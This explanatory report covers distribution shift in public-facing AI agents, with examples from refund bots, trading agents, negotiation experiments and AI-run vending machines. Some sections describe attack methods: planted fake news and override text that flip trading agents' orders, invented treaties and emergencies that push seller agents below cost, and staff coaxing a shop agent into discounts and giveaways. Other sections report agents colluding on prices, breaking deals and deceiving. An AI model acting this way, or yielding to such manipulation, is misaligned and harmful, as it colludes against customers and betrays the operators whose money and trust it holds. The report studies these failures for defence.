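# Distribution shift in AI agents open to the public: varied phrasing, adversarial prompts and how to detect the change

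## Background: what changes when an AI agent meets the public

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs developers trained or tested a system on and the inputs it receives in use. Machine learning researchers have studied it for decades, mostly in systems that sort or predict, such as a model developed to read scans at one hospital and then used at another with different scanners. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, setting prices or changing records. The text an agent receives, called its prompt, comes partly from the operator (the business that runs the agent), partly from the user, and partly from material the agent reads as it works, such as an order record or a web page.

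### A shop assistant that can issue refunds

Suppose an online shop puts an agent on its website and lets it pay refunds. *τ-bench* (2024) is a standard test of this kind, in which an agent serves the customers of a simulated retailer. The retailer's written policy, reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to identify the customer by email, or by name and postcode, and to refuse requests about anyone else's account. Before a return, exchange or cancellation, the agent must list the details and wait for an explicit yes. If a request falls outside its powers, it must hand the customer to a human.

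The agent acts through tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a function and its inputs. Ordinary software then runs the function. In a transcript in *LifeMem* (2026), a customer gives a name, a postcode and an order number and asks to return a kettle and a wall clock, with the refund going to a credit card. The agent calls one function to look up the customer, another to fetch the order, and a third to register the return with the item numbers and the card. It then tells the customer that the return is under way.

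Software enforces some of the shop's rules. The *τ-bench* function for exchanges returns an error if the order does not exist or has not arrived, whatever the agent has read or written before. Other rules, such as waiting for a yes, are written only in the prompt, so they depend on the language model following them in each conversation, and a mistake can move money. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) makes the same point about fraud, noting that when the target is an agent instead of a person, the harm extends from disclosing text to taking actions, including transferring funds.

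### Why a good test score does not carry over

Before launch, the shop tests its agent on, say, 1,000 requests. Write x for a request together with what the agent can look up about it, y for the right outcome (pay, refuse, pass to a human) and f(x) for what the agent does. A loss function scores each mistake. The simplest gives 1 for a wrong outcome and 0 for a right one, though the shop could use the money lost instead. If the test requests come from a distribution P, the risk of the agent under P is its expected loss:

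R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, R_P(f) is the failure rate on requests drawn from P. In use, requests come from some other distribution Q, and the shop's profits depend on R_Q(f), which *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) calls the deployment risk. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f), where Δ is the difference in risk caused by the change in distribution. Running more tests drawn from P gives a more precise estimate of R_P but no information about Δ.

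Without further assumptions, Δ can be large no matter how good the score is, as Zhao shows in a short proof. The proof uses a set A of requests that never occur under P but sometimes occur under Q. In the shop example, A could be returns by people who received the item as a gift. Suppose two shops have identical written instructions and test requests, none of which mention gifts, but only one shop wants to refund gift recipients. The test results are the same for both, so a developer who sees only the tests will release the same agent in both. Any gift request the agent handles correctly in one shop it handles wrongly in the other, so in at least one shop it fails on at least half of A.

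Even tests that cover every kind of request can mislead if their proportions differ from those in real use. Reliability engineers call the distribution over the kinds of requests a system receives its operational profile. The overall failure rate is then a weighted sum, p_1θ_1 + p_2θ_2 + ..., where p_k is the share of requests of kind k and θ_k is the failure rate on that kind. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that read hazard statements off the web pages of the European Chemicals Agency. One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, made no errors in 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement and 30 errors in 70 runs on substances with several. If 80% of requests are of the harder kind, as the paper assumes, these rates give an overall failure rate of about 34%. If only 20% are, it is below 9%. The sample is tiny, nine substances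 submitted ten times each, but the formula holds regardless of sample size.

The 80% was declared rather than taken from a usage log. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) also had no real usage data, so it built simulated profiles from benchmark datasets and left estimating profiles from actual use to future work.

### Covariate, concept and strategic shift

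Covariate shift is a change in the requests an agent receives that leaves the correct response to each request the same. After Christmas, a shop receives more returns, with more of them in Spanish and more typed hurriedly on a phone, but it should handle each one as it would have in October. Sometimes only the phrasing differs, and that can be enough to change what an agent does.

Under concept shift, the right answer to the same request changes. When the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, some requests that used to qualify for a refund no longer do. An agent still applying the old rule will fail on messages identical to ones it passed in testing, and nothing in the incoming text reveals the failure. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines both terms in the same way and adds label shift, a change in how often each right answer occurs. For example,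 a faulty batch of kettles raises the share of customers who are owed money.

Strategic shift occurs when people change their requests because of how the agent responds. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and may alter their own input at a cost. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils by the number of books at home because that number predicts success, and parents can then fill an attic with unread books. Acceptance scores +1 in the model and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected alters the input whenever doing so secures acceptance at a cost below 2. With a refund agent, altering a request takes a few seconds of typing, and the gain may be the price of a television.

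Hardt and colleagues assume that people can change their input but not the right answer, so every change is an attempt to game the rule. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) drops that assumption, because what people do to get a better result can also change the result they deserve. A customer who learns that the agent refuses returns of opened goods might lie about the seal, or might stop opening boxes before deciding whether to keep the contents. The shop would receive the same message in both cases, but only the customer with the unopened box is owed a refund.

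Strategic shift does not require bad intent. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change was a shift of 14.9 percentage points from stating the requested action to leaving it implicit. Šekrst and Karlić read this as a sign that users had learned how much the system could infer from a shorter message, although conversations that people chose to share may not represent all users.

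Because Q depends on the agent, there may be no single Q to test against. *Performative Prediction* (2023) notes that standard machine learning assumes a model's predictions cannot affect the process that generates the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys work that drops this assumption. It writes D(θ) for the distribution that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use, so each model has its own distribution.

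*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but the newer model succeeds on 70% of difficult requests and the older one on 30%. The newer model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and users who receive an excellent draft come back with something difficult. Out of 100 users per model, 90 return for a second round. With the newer model, 80 of them bring a difficult request, compared with 10 with the older one. Over both rounds, the newer model succeeds about 81% of the time and the older one about 87%. The newer model does better on a fixed set of requests, but the older one does better in a live comparison that counts usable drafts. A failure rate that rises after release may therefore mean that users have come to trust the agent with harder work.

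### The reference distribution

Measuring a shift requires a reference distribution, P. For a classifier trained on labelled scans, P is the set of scans. A language model has no equivalent, because its training text takes in much of the internet. Zhao describes that mixture as opaque and uncontrolled, which makes it hard to state what it covers. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) cites this difficulty as the main reason there is little research on detecting unfamiliar inputs to these models. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment designed around a model trained from scratch on simple machine-written stories without spelling mistakes, so that adding typos to the stories would produce inputs certain to be new to the model.

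Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, can stay almost the same when users' prompts change. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) tested this on real user prompts, with the prompts used for fine-tuning (the later, narrower stage of training) as the baseline. MAUVE, a measure of how alike two collections of text are, on which 1 means the same, averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods, against 0.96 for random samples from the whole pool. Perplexity stayed close to its value for random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suspect that the model's earlier training covered so much text that little in the prompts was new to it. The model still gave worse answers on the shifted prompts.

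The useful baseline for an agent is therefore its reference distribution, the set of requests on which its operator judged it good enough to release. For the shop, that is the 1,000 test requests and their correct outcomes under the return policy in force at the time. The operator can store and count these requests and compare later traffic with them, but can't do any of this with the internet.

The reference distribution also differs from the set of requests the agent is allowed to serve. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) uses the operator's written policy to separate in-scope from out-of-scope requests. A gift return may be in scope but missing from the tests, and a careful operator will test some forbidden requests to see whether the agent refuses them.

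### Ordinary and hostile users

Open deployment is use in which people can send the agent any text they like. Some will send adversarial prompts, text written to make the agent act against its operator's or user's interests. If a is the share of requests that are hostile in this sense, the failure rate in use splits in two:

R = (1 − a) × r_ordinary + a × r_adversarial

In this invented example, a shop's agent fails on 1% of test requests, 3% of requests from ordinary users, whose messages vary more than the tests, and 20% of requests from hostile users.

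| Hostile share (a) | Ordinary failures per 10,000 requests | Hostile failures per 10,000 requests | Failure rate R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 299 | 10 | about 3.1% |
| 10%, after a trick spreads | 270 | 200 | 4.7% |

When 0.5% of users are hostile, ordinary customers account for nearly all of the rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3.1%, so an operator who watches only the average would barely notice the hostile users. But if an ordinary mistake loses the shop £10 and a hostile one £500 (also invented figures), the 10 hostile failures cost £5,000 and the 299 ordinary ones about £3,000. With money as the loss function, the same risk formula attributes most of the risk to hostile users.

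The two failure rates can differ greatly. Lei and colleagues gave 20 open-weight models (models anyone can download) narrow roles with written limits and asked them questions outside those limits. The models failed to turn away 12.24% of the plain questions and 70.72% of the same questions disguised as in-scope requests. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and answering a harmless off-topic question is a mild failure, so the rates do not carry over to refunds.

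The share of hostile conversations is harder to estimate. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) classified 2.2 million conversations and counted about 5% as attempts, successful or not, to get harmful output. That figure is a rough guide at best. The classification was based on the toxicity of the text rather than the user's intent, so a polite customer with a false story about a broken kettle would count as normal. Some of the data also came from hacking events, where people attack the model on purpose.

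The share of adversarial prompts can also jump. In 2023 a software engineer found that the chatbot of a car dealership in Watsonville, California, would write computer code, and posted screenshots. According to Upworthy's *Software engineer tricks a car dealership chatbot*, others then flooded the site, and one of them got the chatbot to agree to sell a car worth over $76,000 for one dollar. The dealership shut the chatbot down and did not honour the sale. Such stories need checking, since Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* found that similar viral posts about McDonald's in 2026 were probably fabricated.

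A single customer can expose a business to large losses by manipulating its chatbot. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* reports a UK shop owner's complaint that a customer talked the shop's chatbot into a 25% discount, then 80%, and placed an order of more than £8,000. The owner expected to lose thousands on materials alone, and the customer threatened to sue if the order fell through. Chatbots can also make expensive mistakes with users who aren't trying to manipulate them. Fast Company recalls that Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a discount procedure that did not exist, and the customer then bought full-price tickets. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its website had told the customer.

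A structured market is a trading setting where messages have a fixed format, participants can take only a few actions, and software enforces the rules. A hostile trader there can still place a misleading order but cannot send the agent free-form text. How much less stable is an agent when it is open to the public than in such a market, why, and how would its operator notice?

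## What a structured market keeps fixed and what it leaves open

An electronic stock exchange is the standard example of a structured market. An order is a record with a few typed fields: the stock, whether to buy or sell, the number of shares, the order type and usually a price limit. A language model can fill one in as easily as a person can. The trading agent in Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) reads prices and news and returns four values: an action (buy, sell or hold), a whole number of shares, and two prices at which to close the position.

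### An order's path through an exchange

Software checks each order before it can trade and rejects any that has no stock symbol or has a word where the share count belongs. The broker then checks the order against risk limits. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers with access to an exchange to reject orders that would push a customer or the firm itself over a preset credit or capital limit, and orders whose price or size suggests a mistake.

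An order that passes goes to the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. The engine normally fills the best-priced order first and, among equal prices, the earliest. If prices move too far, a circuit breaker halts trading. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) models the US version for large stocks as keeping the price within 5% of its average over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

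Orders sent to the matching engine have no field for free text, so a seller can't plead hardship to get a better price or pose as the exchange's administrator. In the online shop, a customer who wants a refund can try both, because the language model that reads their message also decides whether to pay it.

A fixed format also limits the number of possible inputs. Suppose an exchange accepts orders to buy or sell between 1 and 300 shares of one stock, at any price from $95 to $105 in steps of a cent. That gives 2 × 300 × 1,001 = 600,600 possible orders, few enough for a computer to test every one. A 20-word message drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^80 possible forms. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. The advantage shrinks once a trading program has to respond to a series of orders, since ten orders in a row allow about 6 × 10^57 combinations.

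### Valid orders that do damage

Spoofing is an adversarial attack made entirely of valid orders. US law defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order executes. A spoofer who wants to sell places large buy orders just below the market price. Other traders' programs respond to the apparent demand by raising their bids, and the spoofer sells to them and cancels the buy orders. Each order has a valid stock, price and size, and traders routinely cancel honest orders too. Only the trader's intention makes spoofing an offence, and the order format doesn't record it.

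The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator for futures, found in its *Release Number 7486-16* that the trader Navinder Sarao had placed tens of thousands of spoof orders. Sarao manipulated the price of the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014. In May 2026, another trader settled allegations of spoofing in US Treasury futures without admitting or denying them, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026).

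One of Sarao's 12 days was 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash". The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) starts its account of the crash with a mutual fund group that began a program at 2:32 that afternoon to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them back and forth with each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The E-mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

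The program used volume as a sign that there were enough buyers, which is reasonable on most days. On 6 May the value of waiting buy orders in the E-mini fell from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30, and at its lowest point it was $58 million, while volume soared. This is concept shift, because the message format stayed the same but the same volume figure now called for slower selling. The fund had sold a similar block before, partly by hand and with programs that considered price as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, whereas this sale took 20 minutes.

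The safeguards had mixed results. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. In individual shares, many trading firms' own systems had paused automatically, and a significant number of firms then withdrew from the market, which stayed open. With few buyers or sellers left, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

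Knight Capital, a US broker, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces the loss to a faulty software installation. Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, and it reused an old flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, to switch the new code on. A technician missed one server, where the flag still activated a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was originally designed to stop when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter it relied on and did not retest the program. While processing 212 small customer orders, the eighth server sent millions of orders to the market, which resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

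The exchanges executed those orders because each was in a valid format, but the SEC found that Knight had violated Rule 15c3-5. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software connected that limit to the sending of orders. Staff watched the position grow into billions of dollars on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had also sent 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. FINRA supervises US brokers, and its guidance *Market Access Rule* still lists firms with unreasonable capital thresholds and firms that exempt whole types of order from their price checks.

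### Trading agents that read the news

A trading agent built on a language model brings free text back into the market. Its orders have the usual fields, but it may fill them in based on a headline or a social media post that anyone could have written.

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena gave an agent based on GPT-4o-mini the market data for 15 US stocks and compared its decisions with and without planted text. Without planted text, none of 150 repeat runs produced a different order. Text that tried to override the agent's instructions changed 14% of decisions, and fabricated financial news changed 62%. Wang and Saxena argue that fabricated news changed more decisions because the agent's job is to act on news, while planted instructions conflict with that job. Signs of credibility mattered more than the claim itself. In one case, removing the named source from a report that had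 always worked cut its success rate to zero, although the alleged event stayed the same.

A larger model gave only partial protection. On the five strongest attacks, the rate was 65% for GPT-4o-mini, 44% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-5. Labelling the attacks also distorted the test results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never changed its decision when the planted item was labelled as adversarial, but changed it in 46% of trials when the same item appeared as an ordinary headline, so an operator who tested only with labelled attacks would have wrongly judged the model immune.

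These figures count any change in the action or the number of shares, whether or not it lost money. When Wang and Saxena replayed two months of real prices, a single planted false report made little difference to the account and left it slightly better off on average. They did not test whether genuine reports contradicting it would have protected the agent.

Their other paper, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measures what happens when many agents react to the same text. Wang and Saxena told three newer models, each holding 300 shares, about an unsourced report of an investigation into the company. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time and GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. Wang and Saxena also tested the models on real hoaxes, including one posted from the Associated Press's hacked Twitter account in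 2013. Gemini sold in 28% of decisions when the post named President Obama, as the original did, and in 96% when it referred only to the President. In most of the cases where Gemini didn't sell on the original, it identified the post as a hoax or recalled the 2013 hack. A test built from famous hoaxes would therefore make an agent look safer against new hoaxes than it is.

Wang and Saxena then placed up to 800 agents with these measured habits in a simulated market for one stock with a true value of $100. The table shows the average deepest price fall, in percent, with 400 agents that behaved like DeepSeek's model.

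| Safeguard | Fake headline | Moderate wave of selling | Crash the size of 2010's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents, no safeguard | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Agents act on news only if a second source confirms it | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Each agent stops trading after a 3% loss | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Software freezes all the agents' orders after a sharp fall | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |

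Checking sources does not help when the agents react to prices. The software freeze works against all three shocks because it depends only on the price. The exchange's own pause did not start in any of 300 simulated runs with the fake headline. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average and the band fell along with the price. When Wang and Saxena replaced the rule that stops an agent from trading after a 3% loss with one that sells its shares at that point, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each sale pushed other agents over their own thresholds.

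The simulated market has one stock, and the agents in the main runs make decisions on a similar cycle. When their timing varied more, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in only 13% of runs, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Real headlines may also have much less effect than planted ones. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested six general-purpose agents with published news and found that bad headlines did not make them sell. The agents earned as much without any headlines. The difference may be due to the planted reports alleging scandals and investigations, which are rarer and more alarming than most company news.

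### Haggling over coffee beans

In a market where traders can also write to each other, the other party to a deal can be the one who sends false text. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates such a market, with a standard software interface for transactions, and tests agents against psychological persuasion, fake credentials and prompt injection (adversarial prompts placed in material the agent reads). GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable to prompt injection in these tests, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune.

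That near-immunity raised the question of which attacks the researchers had not thought of. To look for them, Huang, Payne and colleagues reduced the simulation to one buyer and one seller, in a game called the Coffee Bean Marketplace (*Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Microsoft Research, May 2026). The seller has 10 coffee beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns, in which they can use tool calls to make an offer or counter-offer, accept, or walk away, and they can send each other free-text messages. Each side's final score is its cash plus the value it puts on its beans, so the seller starts at $40 and the buyer at $30.

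Any price between $4 and $8 benefits both. If the buyer takes five beans at $6, the seller ends with $30 in cash and five beans worth $20, a total of $50, and the buyer ends with five beans worth $40. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds with no special instructions, neither side ended any round worse off.

Huang and colleagues then had a language model read 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from game theory to ancient trade routes, and turn each into about 12 negotiating strategies, or about 30,000 in total. Many were absurd, such as claiming that a treaty capped the price, that an emergency was about to make the beans worthless, or that a mathematical fault kept the buyer's payment software from offering more. A GPT-5 buyer used these strategies against three sellers. The GPT-5 seller accepted less than $4 a bean in 0.5% of interactions, the Gemini 2.5 Flash seller in 0.2%,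 and the seller using the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1%.

Suppose a seller gives in and sells all 10 beans at $2 each. It ends up with $20, when walking away would have left it with beans worth $40 to it. The buyer has $10 left and beans worth $80, a total of $90. The seller's prompt gave it a valuation of $4 per bean, but the software didn't stop it from selling for less.

A price floor in code would have blocked the sale. When the seller's agent tried to accept the offer, the function would have divided $20 by 10 and returned an error because the result, $2, is below the $4 minimum, whatever the buyer wrote about treaties. The same check would have stopped every seller's loss in the experiment, because Huang and colleagues define a loss as a sale below $4. The check has to be in the function that completes the sale, or in software that the agent cannot bypass, whereas Knight's $2 million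 limit was not connected to its orders in this way.

A price floor does not ensure a good price. If the seller lets seven beans go at exactly $4 each, it ends with $28 and three beans worth $12, which is the $40 it started with, and the buyer takes the whole $28 gain. Newer models routinely make this kind of deal. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated to buy a product from a seller agent. The deals nearly always closed, often at the worst price the buyer could accept. Explicitly instructing GPT-5.4 to get the best outcome for the user raised its share of the available gain by only 12 percentage points.

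Code also cannot check a fact that it has no record of. A refund function can refuse to pay more than the customer paid, refuse a second refund on the same order and require that the parcel has arrived. But if the customer writes that the kettle was broken, the only evidence is the message and perhaps a photograph. The limit is still useful because it caps the loss on each false claim at the price of the kettle, but the language model still decides whether to pay. Someone also has to keep the price floor up to date. If the seller's costs rise to $5 a bean, the $4 floor allows sales at a loss.

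Huang and colleagues report a baseline without strategies only for GPT-5, so some of Qwen3-4B's losses may have come from weak bargaining rather than the strange stories. Zero losses in 1,000 rounds is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence and if the rounds are independent. GPT-5's 0.5% is slightly above that. The loss rates are averages over a large pool of strategies, whereas an attacker who can try again would keep the ones that work.

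The set-up is narrow too, with one good, one buyer and models from 2025. The buyer had $30, enough for all 10 beans only at $3 each or less, so the seller could sell the whole stock only at a loss. A real shop has many customers and products, and its agent may not have information on what each item is worth.

### A free-text market that worked

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the best evidence that agents can trade in free text without such trouble. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what negotiating style, and the answers became their agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents posted items, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system. The negotiations followed no fixed protocol, and nobody could intervene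 or approve a deal once trading started.

The agents closed 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. The employees then met to swap the goods. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants rated the deals at about 4. Almost half said they would pay for such a service. The agents' mistakes were mostly harmless. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one the owner already had, and another invented personal details as if it were human.

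Some participants asked for friendly bargaining, and others told their agents to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, but a gap at least that large would occur 43% of the time if the instructions made no difference (p = 0.43). Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of that came from higher asking prices in the interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for this, the remaining advantage was about $1 and not statistically significant (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.778). With 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

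The choice of model had a clearer effect. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, and in two of them each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The people with the weaker agent did not notice, so a business that waited for customers to complain would have missed this loss. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for the others.

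Much of the result probably depended on who took part. The participants were volunteers from one company, trading partly with money the company had given them, and they had to hand over the goods to colleagues in person. One asked for an agent that would come across as nice, not as a haggler. Anthropic notes that it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and warns that agents acting for corporations would face different incentives. In the earlier risk formula, the hostile share a was close to zero, so Project Deal measures only the ordinary failure rate. By contrast, the buyers with strategies in the coffee bean experiment were hostile every time.

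The two experiments also had consistent results on hard bargaining. Huang and colleagues found that models held firm against familiar tactics such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. The aggressive instructions in Project Deal called for similar tactics, but nobody told an agent to invent a treaty. By contrast, Wall Street Journal journalists used made-up company events and fake documents to get an AI-run vending machine to give away snacks and sell at a loss.

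## One AI-run shop in simulation, in an office and in a newsroom

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by having them run companies, began with a simulated vending machine, then put a real one in Anthropic's office and later another in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. In all three, the agent had to choose stock, find suppliers, set prices and stay solvent. The biggest difference was who could write to it: simulated traders, then the staff of an AI company, then journalists. The series is a rough natural experiment, since the users varied by circumstance rather than by research design.

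### A simulated year

In the first version of Andon Labs's simulation, Vending-Bench, software played every other party, including the customers. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* covers nine models and one person who ran the same simulated business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a net worth of $2,217.93, OpenAI's o3-mini with $906.86 and the person with $844.05. The other seven models did worse than the person. In one run, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly treated its orders as delivered, made no sales for ten days and decided to close the business. It then tried to report the daily $2 fee to the FBI as an unauthorised charge.

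*Vending-Bench 2* is the current version of Andon Labs' vending machine simulation. Each run lasts a simulated year and starts with $500. The agent searches the web for wholesalers and orders from them by email. The goods arrive at a storeroom, and the agent moves them into the machine. Sales depend on factors such as price, weekday, season and weather. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

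The second version also draws on what went wrong with the real machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tricks, and the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first with an average final balance of $15,514.70 (± $1,074) over five runs. Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,181.87 (± $2,094) and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged $10,936.76 (± $1,181), which is too close to rank the two from five runs.

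According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks benchmarks, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, four times Astra's result. The $63,000 is not an actual player's score, and the human score of $844.05 from the first version isn't comparable because Andon Labs has since changed both the simulation and the scoring.

In the simulation, suppliers can write to the agent, and so can customers who want refunds. Ordinary buyers only buy more or less as the price and the weather change, so nobody can plead for a discount. The agent's prompt also makes its final bank balance the only measure of success. Under these conditions, recent models tend to be too ruthless. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices by email when they ran competing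 machines. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 had moved back towards the deceptive conduct of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, after an improvement in Opus 4.8.

### The office, phase one

In the first phase of Project Vend, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, selling goods from a small fridge and some baskets. Customers paid at an iPad and wrote to the agent, nicknamed Claudius, on Slack. The agent could search the web, keep notes, change prices and ask Andon Labs staff to restock the shop.

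Anthropic reports that the shop lost money. Its largest loss came from tungsten cubes and other metal novelties, which staff had started requesting as a joke. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them for less than it had paid. Staff also persuaded it to issue discount codes, lower prices it had already quoted, and give away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, replying only that it would keep the request in mind.

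One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed, announced that it would drop discount codes, and was offering them again within days. If it had bought an item for $10 and listed it at $13 (invented figures), staff would have paid $9.75, and the shop would have lost 25 cents on nearly every sale even though the listed price was $3 above cost.

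The same agent refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions to make harmful substances, although Anthropic's staff tried to make it misbehave from the start. The losses came mostly from messages that were harmless in themselves, such as a request for 10% off, which any shop may sometimes want to grant.

### Procedures and a supervisor

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes phase two, in which the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and the business expanded to New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on, but Anthropic had changed many things by then. The agent could see what it had paid for each item in stock, keep records of customers and orders, browse suppliers' websites, and send payment links to collect money before ordering anything.

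Anthropic counts the procedures it imposed among the changes that helped most. In phase one, the agent had responded to requests for unusual items by immediately quoting a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices and waiting times increased but became more realistic.

A procedure like this makes an agent more stable because the agent follows the same steps before each quote, however the customer words the request. One customer may joke about wanting a cube, another may plead, and a third may mention a birthday. If the agent looks up the cost each time, the quote depends more on the supplier's price and less on the customer's wording. But unlike a price floor in code, the procedure was only an instruction in the prompt, so a persuasive customer could talk the agent out of it.

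Anthropic also added a second agent, nicknamed Seymour Cash, to supervise the first. It set sales targets, and the first agent needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. The supervisor turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

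The fall in discounts therefore overstates the improvement. A 25% discount on a $13 item costs the shop $3.25 and a full refund costs it $13, so one extra refund cancels out four avoided discounts. Anthropic suspects the business began to make money in spite of the supervisor. The supervisor ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots, so it was a poor check on the shopkeeper's decisions.

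The customers' behaviour had changed too. Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals, which would have reduced discounts even if the agent had stayed the same. Some had turned to other tricks. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the supervisor. The agent accepted the claim and, after a further request, announced that a member of staff had become the company's actual chief executive. Both agents also agreed to sell onions for January delivery at a fixed price, until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

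### Nearly 70 journalists

Anthropic took the machine to the Wall Street Journal in mid-November 2025, as its own staff were losing interest. The journalist Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, covers three weeks with both versions of the agent. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with a touch screen. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it and logged the contents by hand. The agent started with $1,000 and could spend up to $80 per order, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

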